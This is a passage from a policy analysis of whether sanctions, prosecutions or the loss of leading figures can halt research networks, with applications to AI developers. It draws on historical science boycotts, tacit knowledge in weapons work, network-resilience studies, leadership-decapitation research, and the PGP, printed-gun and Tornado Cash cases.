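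The researchers then compared American fields that had depended on foreign work to different degrees. Biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other camp, while biologists had relied more on American research. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Nobody had dismissed or sanctioned these biochemists, and their country was on the side that imposed the boycott.

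Scientists who lost access to leading foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents. In absolute terms, the more productive half lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. The results hold when the researchers test for the possible effect of war work by excluding chemists, who did the most weapons research, and by allowing for changes that affected all the scientists in one camp and field. The study is less useful for judging the effect of the boycott alone, because its main estimates combine the war years with the years after.

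The excluded side could still make great discoveries. In 1925, while the boycott was in force, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan worked out the first full version of quantum mechanics at Göttingen. They had some outside contact, since Heisenberg had recently worked with Niels Bohr in neutral Copenhagen. Göttingen also had enough first-rate physicists and mathematicians for them to make progress by talking to each other. A smaller, more isolated group would probably have lost more from being excluded.

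### What colleagues cannot learn from papers

A newcomer to a field can read everything its leader published and still be unable to do the leader's work. The sociologist Harry Collins showed this in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found no laboratory that had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and even then they often had trouble.

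Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American designers, who described a kind of judgement that takes years to acquire. The designers had predictions from physics and computer programs, but had to decide how far to trust them. They learned to do this by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

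They also pointed to how long other countries took to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still took four years after 1945 to test its own. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, took more than five years to test one after deciding to build it in January 1947. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to obtain uranium and build reactors. A shortage of material would have delayed them even if their designers had known everything they needed to.

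An American experiment gives a reason to doubt the strong version of the argument. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. After about three years they had produced a design that experts considered credible. However, they had unusual help, because they could describe a test and receive a calculated result. They also did not have to build anything, which is where a lack of practical skill would probably have shown.

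The United States later lost some of this practical skill by accident. In the 2000s it needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) found that officials had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s and that nearly all the staff who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment programme by at least a year. Scientists at Los Alamos later explained that the original process had worked partly because of an impurity whose importance the workers had not understood, which means that even full access to those workers might not have solved the problem.

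So people did replace the missing expertise, given enough time and money. The case for targeting individuals to remove their tacit knowledge is therefore strongest when a government wants to delay research. The delay will be longest where only a few people have done the work, they all work in the same building, and they have trained nobody else.

### What carries over to AI

The study of 452 deaths is the best evidence that outsiders can replace a leading scientist, but sanctions do not always remove the researcher. An asset freeze may leave an AI researcher in charge of the same laboratory, and outsiders who avoided competing with that person would then have no new reason to enter the field. Imprisonment creates a vacancy, though only a brief one in Linwei Ding's case. An exit ban is more like the boycott than like a death.

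Sanctions, prosecutions and killings of nuclear scientists can also frighten potential successors, who may expect the same treatment, whereas a death from cancer does not. The China Initiative frightened many scientists who had not been accused of anything. Outsiders might therefore enter a field more slowly after a government punishes its leading scientist than after that scientist dies of an illness, even if the same number of outsiders have the right skills. They might instead enter faster if the scientist's own government responds by offering money and prestige to whoever takes over.

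AI companies also differ from the medical fields in the study because they keep some of their work secret. Outsiders in those medical fields could read the same journals as the star's closest colleagues. Someone who wanted to replace an AI company's research director would have to learn the unpublished engineering from inside the company or rediscover it, even if the company publishes its models' weights. Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research.

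In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records to follow inventors, many of whom work in companies, after a co-inventor died prematurely. Eight years later, the survivors' citation-weighted patents were down by about 15 per cent and their earnings by about 4 per cent. Close partners seem at least as hard to replace in invention as in academic science. But the study does not show whether outsiders filled the gap, which matters more for a whole field.

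Training a leading AI model also takes a great deal of compute, while most of the subfields in the medical study needed only an ordinary laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over when research depends on expensive, specialised equipment, because the rules for using it are likely to favour insiders. The closest test they could run was on subfields that rely on large clinical trials, where they found effects of similar size but had too few cases to be sure. If they are right about equipment, the company that owns the data centre will probably replace a lost AI leader with someone from its own staff, and the work would continue under the same hierarchy.

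Finally, the outsiders in the medical study had funding and could work legally. After a star's death, the number of NIH grants supporting work in the subfield fell by about 23 per cent for the star's collaborators and rose by about 12 per cent for everyone else. Newcomers to a banned kind of AI could not openly apply for such grants or recruit students. Legal status and funding are not enough by themselves, since the German departments kept hiring and still declined. But China's government can offer both to anyone who takes over from a sanctioned developer of large models, and it can draw on people who already do similar work. Developers of a prohibited system, such as one for social scoring in Europe, would have to find successors among people who would risk losing lawful jobs.

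## What decentralised leadership is, and when it survives the loss of leaders

Leadership is decentralised if several people or groups can decide and act without a single centre, but people often call any group decentralised if it has survived the loss of its leader. Such a group may have responded to the loss in any of five ways.

### Five responses to losing a leader

Succession means that one person takes the leader's place with roughly the same powers, as happened twice at the Moscow seminar for scientists barred from emigrating. The sign of succession is that decisions still go through one person, whom the other members can name.

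Relocation means that the same people continue their work elsewhere, as Manus's founders did in Singapore. An investigator can confirm it by comparing staff, owners and signatories before and after the move. A network can be spread over many countries without having many leaders. The Khan network, for example, sold nuclear technology through suppliers on several continents under one man's direction.

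To outsiders, a network with an anonymous leader looks like one with decentralised leadership, because officials cannot name a leader in either case. Bitcoin's inventor, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, decided what went into the software until other developers took over around the end of 2010, yet nobody outside could identify Nakamoto. Internal messages are better evidence of how a network is led, because they show whether members wait for one person's approval.

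A state can also absorb a group by taking over its funding and command. After 1945 the US Army brought Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his German colleagues to America, where he continued to direct them under American orders. The team was both relocated and absorbed, but it kept its hierarchy. Absorption can be identified from a group's budgets and appointments, and above all from who can dismiss its director.

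Comparing who could spend money, recruit, start a project or publish without permission before and after the loss of a leader shows whether leadership has decentralised. Suppose a laboratory's director approved every large training run, and after her arrest three team leaders each start runs from their own budgets. Leadership has then decentralised, and the evidence would be stronger if one of the three also left and the other two carried on without a replacement. If all three need the same investor's consent, however, the investor has become the new centre.

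A group can survive under any of the five responses, so its survival doesn't show which one occurred. It may also survive because the missing leader did very little, or because its software runs without anyone in charge, as Tornado Cash did after the US government sanctioned it. The famous examples are also a biased sample. Groups that split into quarrelling factions and then give up are rarely cited as examples of decentralisation, so a list of decentralised groups that survived is little evidence of how likely survival is.

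### Twelve people in a star and a ring

A small example shows what a group gains and loses by having no central organiser. Suppose twelve people work on a project and pass messages only to people they know. In a star network, one organiser knows the other eleven, who do not know each other. In a ring network, each person knows only their two neighbours.

Twelve people make 66 pairs. In the star, the 11 pairs that include the organiser are one step apart and the other 55 are two steps apart, so the average distance is (11 + 110) / 66, or 1.83 steps. In the ring, everyone has two people at each distance from one to five steps and one person six steps away. The distances to the other 11 people add up to 36 steps, an average of 3.27. News therefore takes nearly twice as long, on average, to pass between two people in the ring as in the star.

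Removing the organiser from the star leaves eleven people with no links to one another. If anyone leaves the ring, the other eleven can still reach one another along a line, though the average distance between them rises to 4 steps. But a second loss will usually cut the line in two.

The two arrangements also differ in how many people an arrest could expose. Each person in the ring can name two others, while the star's organiser can name eleven and everyone else in the star can name only the organiser. The average number of contacts is almost the same (1.83 in the star and 2 in the ring). But if everyone arrested names all their contacts, arresting an ordinary member and then the organiser exposes the whole star. Arresting someone in the ring and then a neighbour exposes four people, and police continuing this way would need ten arrests to learn all twelve names.

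Two further arrangements show that a group can be both fast and robust if its members can afford more contacts:

| Arrangement | Links | Average steps | After losing the best-connected person | Most names one person could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 11 | 1.83 | 11 isolated people | 11 |
| Ring | 12 | 3.27 | 11 connected, 4 steps apart on average | 2 |
| Two organisers who know everyone | 21 | 1.68 | 11 connected, 1.82 steps apart on average | 11 |
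| Everyone knows everyone | 66 | 1 | 11 connected, 1 step apart | 11 |

With two organisers, the group communicates faster than the star and survives the loss of either one. But it needs nearly twice as many working relationships, and a second person could name every member. A secret group therefore has to give up some speed, robustness or secrecy, while an open group can be both fast and robust because it doesn't need to hide its members' names.

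Conspirators have had to choose between a dense, efficient network with visible central players and a more secure one built from small, trusted subgroups. *Sociometric network analysis in illicit drugs research*, a review, describes how one researcher compared drug-trafficking networks with networks that combine drugs and terrorism to see which structure they tended to have. *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner, examines illegal price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment. These conspirators put concealment ahead of efficiency, but the type of product also affected how they organised. Those who fixed prices for steam turbines, which are complicated and built to order, had a more centralised network than those who dealt in simpler equipment. Developing a large AI model also requires constant consultation on complicated matters,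 so a team that dispersed to protect itself would probably work more slowly.

These diagrams show who talks to whom, not who decides. Everyone in a ring may obey one member, and the member at the centre of a star may only pass on messages.

### Random failure and targeted removal

In the star, a random accident does little harm eleven times out of twelve, while a deliberate attack on the organiser destroys the group. In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* that some very large networks have a similar weakness. They generated two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one kind, they placed the links at random, so most points had roughly four. In the other, called scale-free, new points tended to attach to points that already had many links, which produced a few hubs with a great many links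 and left most points with very few.

The physicists then deleted points, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining points. Deleting 5 per cent of a scale-free network at random left this distance unchanged, but deleting the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. In the evenly linked network, the choice of points made no substantial difference.

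A network breaks into small pieces once enough points are deleted. The scale-free network broke up after losing its best-connected 18 per cent. The evenly linked one broke up after losing about 28 per cent, however the physicists chose which points to delete. A map of the Internet with 6,209 points broke up after losing only about the best-connected 3 per cent.

In a scale-free community of 10,000 people, 18 per cent is 1,800 people and even 3 per cent is 300, so this result does not prove that removing a handful of leaders breaks a network, although people sometimes cite it as proof. No government has sanctioned AI researchers on anything like that scale. Losing a few hubs would lengthen the routes between the other members well before it separated them, which is a reason to expect delay.

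The physicists' model also leaves out repair. When they deleted a point, nothing replaced it and its former neighbours formed no new links. Computers on a damaged network may behave like that for a while, but two researchers who have lost a mutual contact can write to each other.

### Criminal networks that reorganise

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot used Dutch police intelligence to build a computer model of a network of people involved in growing cannabis. After they removed someone, the model replaced them with another member of the network. They compared several ways of choosing whom to remove and who would take over.

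The simulated network often became more efficient after a targeted removal, because the remaining members formed more direct connections. These connections also made it less secure, since each member could lead police to more of the others. Duijn and colleagues concluded that police should act early, before a network is well organised, and should expect to keep going for a long time. Because the reorganisation was simulated, the study shows only what a real network might do. It also measures how easily members can reach each other but does not measure how many of them are in charge.

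*Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, explains why criminal networks can replace people quickly. Criminals often find replacements among relatives and other existing contacts, and a network with many overlapping relationships can keep working when some of them break. The study distinguishes a network's ability to absorb a loss from its ability to change structure in response. Its model has a fixed set of contacts, so it can test only the first ability and not the claim that networks adapt, which is about the second.

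*Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* (2026) cites comparative research finding that Mafia-type networks built on personal contact are more fragile under targeted removal of members than decentralised or ideological networks, but often recover faster. A study that ended soon after the removals would therefore overstate the damage.

Police may do better by targeting ordinary participants. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, used records of 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of an online market to simulate three approaches. Removing the most important users worked on a large scale. But when only a small part of the network was attacked, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more deals. Buyers in an illegal market are probably quicker to leave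 than researchers with salaries and careers, so the sizes of these effects would not carry over to research networks.

### Wealth managers for oligarchs

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments sanctioned Russian billionaires, some of whom moved their assets out of reach with expert help. In *Complex Systems of Secrecy*, Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023) asked whether the experts would have been better targets. They used leaked records of offshore companies to connect 79,458 clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States with 5,711 intermediaries, mainly lawyers, accountants and other wealth managers. Then, for each place, they deleted the three managers with the most clients, one after another.

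The networks of Russian and Chinese clients collapsed after one or two deletions, while those of American and Hong Kong clients hardly changed. Chang and colleagues suggest that rich people in countries with weak legal protection confide in very few advisers. Of 26 sanctioned Russians in the records, six used Markom Management, a London firm with 369 clients, while only two used the Bermuda branch of Appleby, a law firm with more than 72,000.

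This is the clearest evidence that secrecy can create a weak point, but part of the collapse follows from the way the test works. The average client in the records had 1.036 intermediaries, so nearly everyone had just one. Deleting a manager therefore also removed most of that manager's clients from the map. Real clients who lost a manager would still have their money and could look for another. The records are also incomplete, so a client who seems to have one manager may have others whose files never leaked.

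Chang and colleagues argue that good wealth managers are hard to replace because they have to combine the laws of several countries and keep a client's trust, whereas the companies that file the paperwork for offshore trusts need only routine skills. That is plausible, but the simulation does not measure how long a replacement takes. In 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union began to ban some professional services to Russians, which Chang and colleagues saw as a possible real-world test.

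In the Russian network, the researchers' first deletion could do more damage if they chose a manager on many of the shortest routes between people, rather than the person with the most contacts. Such a broker may know few people but connect groups that otherwise have no contact. In AI, the equivalent might be someone who arranges access to compute but isn't named on any paper. The IAPS proposal to deter the suppliers of Chinese AI developers rests on a similar idea.

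### Removing the leaders of armed groups

Political scientists have studied what happens when real groups lose real leaders, mostly in wars and campaigns against terrorism. They disagree. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that killing or capturing leaders is usually ineffective and sometimes counterproductive. Two studies from 2012 found the opposite, Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, and Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* The three differ in whom they studied and in what they counted as success:

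| Study | Sample | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 cases of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | Whether the group collapsed within two years | Groups that kept their leaders | Groups that lost leaders collapsed less often |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups and 204 removals, 1970–2008 | How soon the group stopped attacking for good | Groups that had not lost a leader | Groups that lost leaders were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
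| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | Whether the campaign ended, and whether the government won, that year | Attempts that failed | Ending 27 percentage points likelier, victory 32 points likelier |

Even the raw shares in the two studies conflict. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 per cent of the groups in Jordan's study that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher share than among those whose leaders came under attack. In Price's data, 93 of the 131 groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008 (71 per cent), compared with 44 of the 76 that did not lose one (58 per cent). Price left out groups that had carried out fewer than four attacks or killed no one, unless major powers had listed them as terrorists. Part of the difference between the studies might come from short-lived groups that fell apart before anyone targeted their leaders.

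Selection can seriously bias the results of this research in either direction. A government may catch a leader because the group is already failing and its members have started to inform on each other. Such a group would have collapsed anyway, so removing the leader looks more effective than it is. But a group that lasts thirty years also has more chances to lose a leader than one that lasts two. The groups that lost leaders will then include many of the most durable ones, which will make removal look ineffective.

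Price deals with the second bias by following each group from year to year and estimating its risk of ending before and after it lost a leader. Johnston deals with the first by comparing successful and failed attempts to remove leaders, because luck often decides which succeed. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Of the 118 attempts, 46 removed the leader. Countries where attempts succeeded had somewhat larger populations than those where attempts failed, but were similar in wealth, type of government and terrain. Campaigns in the sample had only about a 9 per cent chance of ending in any year, so an increase of 27 percentage points is very large.

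Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, accepted that both studies were rigorous but disputed what they had shown. Johnston's comparison groups had all come under attack, and some may have lost leaders at other times, so Jordan wanted a comparison with groups that had never lost one. About 30 per cent of the groups in Price's study that lost a leader ended within two years. Jordan argued that if others ended ten years later, something else may have been the cause. Price had already objected to her own two-year limit for the opposite reason, because a measure against a group can do lasting damage without destroying it quickly.

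Of the three designs, Johnston's best separates the effect of a removal from the circumstances around it, but it covers only insurgencies and only effects within a year. Price and Jordan agree that losing a leader has much less effect on older groups, which matters for targeting. Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a summary by Price, reports that losing a leader in a group's first year raises the risk that the group ends more than eightfold. The increase is half that after ten years, and after about twenty there may be no effect. Johnston found signs of a larger effect in older campaigns, but he divided them at ten years, and Jordan thinks finer categories might have changed the result.

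None of the three studies supports the claim that attacks make groups stronger by decentralising them. Price measured structure by recording whether a group had one leader or several, and found no significant effect on how long groups lasted. He called the measure weak, since two leaders can run a strict hierarchy together. Johnston found little evidence that removals flatten organisations, or that flatter ones withstand them better. He thought dispersal might weaken a group, because separate cells struggle to organise anything large.

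In Jordan's case studies, groups that were already highly decentralised when they lost a leader coped better. In her reply to Johnston, however, she accepts that a group forced to decentralise by the loss may well be weaker for it. Such a group has to train several people to make decisions, and learn to trust their judgement, in the middle of a crisis, whereas an already decentralised group has had time to do so beforehand. If she is right, a decentralised community's survival is no evidence that a centralised one could save itself by dispersing.

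Jordan's later book offers even less support for decentralisation, because it attributes resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Its data cover more than 1,000 removals across 180 groups, according to Texas National Security Review (2021). One of her cases is Hamas. According to a review from NDU Press (2023), its leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, helped by a well-structured bureaucracy, social services and community support. A bureaucracy survives mainly through succession, because it has defined posts and rules for filling them. So the groups that best withstand losing their leaders may include some of the most hierarchical. Tankel concludes in *No Silver Bullets*, a review of the book, that removing leaders is neither a panacea nor entirely fruitless.

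### Lawful research communities

A research community differs from an armed group in ways that mostly make its leaders easier to replace. Price thinks terrorist groups depend on their leaders because they are violent, secret and held together by values instead of money. A commercial AI laboratory is not violent, keeps only some of its work secret and pays its staff well. Price expects organisations that pay well, such as drug cartels, to find successors easily. After police killed Pablo Escobar in 1993, his Medellín cartel fell apart, but the cocaine trade carried on through others. Similarly, a laboratory could collapse without its director while the field continued elsewhere.

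But not every kind of leader can be replaced by offering more money. When few people have run large training jobs, a high salary mostly moves them from one laboratory to another.

The studies of armed groups also measure the wrong outcome for research. They count a group as alive if it keeps attacking. A similar test for a laboratory, whether it still publishes, could miss its decline. German university departments published for years after the Nazi dismissals while falling steadily behind their rivals. A better measure would be how long a laboratory takes to reach results that comparable laboratories have already achieved.

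Network models have a different weakness, because most start with a fixed set of people. In Azoulay and colleagues' study of eminent life scientists, a map of the scientists' collaborators would have left out the outsiders who took over after one of the scientists died. Maps based on joint papers also miss engineers, funders and friends who never publish together.

Lawful researchers can safely have many more contacts than criminals can. They meet at conferences, publish their methods and change employers, so their communities are closer to a network in which everyone knows everyone than to a ring, in which each person knows only two others. This makes them robust as long as their work is legal. If a government bans the work, it can use their publications and conference programmes to identify suspects. Those who continued would have to cut their contacts, and would face the same choice between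 speed and secrecy as any other covert group. Evidence that an open field survived the loss of its leaders therefore does not show that it would survive a ban.

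## Cryptography, printed guns and Tornado Cash: technologies that can be copied

Some restricted technologies consist entirely of information. Once someone publishes an encryption program or the design file for a gun, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and arresting the author does not remove the copies. People who expect networks to outlast sanctions can point to three American cases: the encryption program PGP, Defense Distributed's printed guns, and Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The US government acted against the people behind all three. All three remain available, but the effects on their users and developers were very different.

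### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Until the 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to let ordinary people encrypt their email. The sender locks a message with a key that the recipient has made public, and only the recipient's private key can unlock it. Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001) describes how Zimmermann hurried to release PGP in June 1991 because a Senate bill urged companies to ensure the government could read private messages. Friends put the program on American computer networks, and people abroad soon had copies.

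Two customs agents questioned Zimmermann in February 1993. A federal prosecutor in California then spent almost three years investigating whether putting PGP on the internet amounted to exporting a weapon. In January 1996 the government dropped the case without charging anyone or giving a reason, so no court decided whether Zimmermann or his friends had broken the law.

PGP was already an international project before the investigation began. Volunteers in the Netherlands, New Zealand and elsewhere helped write version 2.0, and they released it from outside the United States in September 1992, five months before the agents' visit. Americans who downloaded it were importing encryption, which was legal. Export law therefore influenced where the volunteers released PGP, but the investigation of Zimmermann cannot have caused the work to spread.

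Zimmermann also stayed in charge throughout, so the case does not show whether PGP could have continued without him. The investigation may have strengthened his position. It made him famous, supporters contributed to his legal costs, and in 1996 he founded a company to sell PGP.

### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of the controls

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department told him that he did, and at first it said this applied even to the academic paper explaining the method. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

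Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government rewrote its rules before they did, and Patel dismissed the rest of Bernstein's lawsuit in 2003, leaving him without a binding precedent from the appeals court. A different appeals court ruled in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

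By then the government had lifted most of the controls. President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export strong encryption to most customers and let anyone post published source code online after notifying the government.

Software companies had lobbied for this for years because they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Lance Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999). A majority of the House of Representatives had also sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. PGP's spread, Bernstein's lawsuit and the industry's lobbying all pushed the government to loosen the controls, and it is hard to say how much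 each contributed. Only the lawsuit and the lobbying could make it legal to work on encryption openly, though PGP's spread weakened the argument that controls kept encryption out of foreign hands.

The controls slowed the adoption of strong encryption. For much of the 1990s American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to break a message encrypted this way in eight days. Foreigners could use PGP instead, but most people found it too difficult. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third managed it. Strong encryption reached the general public mainly through companies that could lawfully build it into products people already used.

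### Cody Wilson and the gun designers

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. *Forbes* reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days. The State Department then asked Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, to take down the Liberator files and nine other sets while officials decided whether publishing them required an export licence. Wilson complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

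Wilson sued in 2015, arguing as Bernstein had that the government was restraining speech. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish. Several states then sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. The government moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in 2020, but it kept a licence requirement for posting ready-to-print gun files online. That requirement took effect after another appeals court ruling in 2021. Encryption developers had won the right to post their code, but gun designers who made the same free-speech argument still needed a licence.

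Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, resigned in September 2018 after Texas police charged him with a sexual offence unrelated to the company. Paloma Heindorff, who already worked there, took over as director, and Wilson later returned. Of the five responses to losing a leader, this was succession, and the company kept its hierarchy.

Deterrence Dispensed, an online network of gun designers who worked under pseudonyms, seems at first to be a better example of decentralisation. In a 2019 article for *Wired*, the journalist Jake Hanrahan described it as having no headquarters or real leader, which its members believed would make it impossible to stop.

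Later research showed that some members mattered much more than others. In *Behind the Mask* (2023), Rajan Basra, a terrorism researcher at King's College London, studied the network's best-known designer, a young man in Germany who called himself JStark. JStark released a printed carbine in 2020 that people in many countries copied. German police searched his home in June 2021, and he died two days later. In 2024 the *New York Times* traced another prominent designer, known as Ivan the Troll, to a licensed gun maker in Illinois.

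The claim that the network had no leader was partly true. Its members could publish a design without asking anyone, which fits the definition of decentralised leadership. But they were less equal than their pseudonyms made them look. A few skilled members designed the guns that everyone else copied.

The work continued after JStark's death. *Beyond the FGC-9* (2025), by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Zoltán Füredi, describes a comparable gun released in 2024 by a Brazilian designer who also used a pseudonym. This is fair evidence that the network could replace even a leading designer, though doing so may have taken years.

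The printed-gun case is much weaker evidence that government pressure caused the decentralisation. Deterrence Dispensed appeared six years after the State Department's letter, while Wilson's company was still operating. Printers had also become cheaper and better by then. Some people would probably have begun designing guns independently even if the State Department had left Wilson alone.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people made a gun. In an earlier study, *The Future is Now* (2022), Basra found at least nine cases since 2019 of extremists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia who had made printed guns or tried to. He did not count ordinary criminals or hobbyists, and the police never learn about some makers. Even so, probably only a small fraction of the people who have the files have made a gun.

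### How Tornado Cash runs without its authors

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record of transactions, and thousands of computers around the world keep identical copies of it. The record can also contain programs, called smart contracts. When someone sends a request to a smart contract and pays a small fee, the computers on the network run the program and check that they all get the same result. The program's author does not have to do anything, or even know that it has run.

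Developers can keep a key that lets them change or switch off their program. The developers of Tornado Cash gave theirs up in May 2020, and after that no one could alter the main contracts. To stop the program, a government would have had to persuade the people running Ethereum's computers, in many countries, to refuse requests to it.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools many people's money to conceal who sent what to whom. Users deposit a fixed amount and receive a secret code, which they can later use to withdraw the same amount to a new address without revealing which deposit was theirs. Their privacy depends on how many others are using the pool. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?* explains that when a thousand deposits are waiting, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, whereas an investigator who sees only nine has a short list.

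Tornado Cash's contracts need no staff, but most people relied on others to use them. Volunteers and companies ran the website, the digital wallets and the connections to Ethereum, and middlemen called relayers submitted withdrawals for a fee. Unlike the contracts, these people and companies could be fined or arrested.

### The sanctions and the court ruling

OFAC sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use the program. OFAC had sanctioned a mixer before, but that one was a business with operators. *The TOP Takeover*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calls the Tornado Cash listing the first time the US government had sanctioned open-source software instead of a person or organisation.

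The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. TRM Labs gives the same figure for all the deposits the program had received, so the Treasury seems to have counted every deposit as laundered. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which estimated that about 70 per cent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. If that is right, the criminal share was closer to $2 billion.

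A group of Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. OFAC can block only property, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not property. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that property needs an owner who can control it and keep others out, which nobody could do with these contracts. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner.

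The ruling was narrow. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that it did not cover contracts that someone can still change. The judges also did not decide whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. The ruling therefore gives less protection to developers who keep control of their program, perhaps to repair it, than to those who give up control.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It then told the lower court that the case was "now moot". The users wanted a judgment that would stop the Treasury from relisting the program, which the court issued in April.

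OFAC kept Roman Semenov, a developer and co-founder of Tornado Cash whom it had listed in 2023, under sanctions when it removed the software from its list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The argument that had succeeded for the software did not apply to him, because he is a person and can own property.

### The prosecutions of the developers

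Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living in Amsterdam, within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judges held him responsible for laundering $1.2 billion, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*, though Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* gives $2.2 billion. The court found that Tornado Cash was by its nature a tool for criminals, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that most of its use was lawful.

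Pertsev appealed, and a court let him leave prison during the appeal, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. At a preliminary hearing, his lawyers asked for information about the tracing software behind some of the evidence, L33tz reported in *Pertsev Appeal*. In June 2026, TRM Labs described the developers as still in criminal proceedings.

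American police arrested Roman Storm, the third founder, in August 2023. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025).

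Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all counts, and prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided ones. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that Failla postponed the retrial to April 26, 2027, while Storm's request was still pending. Storm was free on $2 million bail, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

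At a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself. He said it was not, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Prosecutors argue that Storm did much more than write code, since he kept updating the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. Storm's lawyers reply that knowing about other people's misuse does not prove criminal intent. If the prosecutors are right, a developer who publishes a program and stops working on it runs less legal risk than one who keeps maintaining it.

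### What the sanctions did to Tornado Cash's use

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the largest comparison, counted every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 19, 2025. Within a month of the sanctions, the number of transactions and the number of first-time addresses had each fallen by more than 90 per cent on all three blockchains. The pools for the largest deposits emptied fastest.

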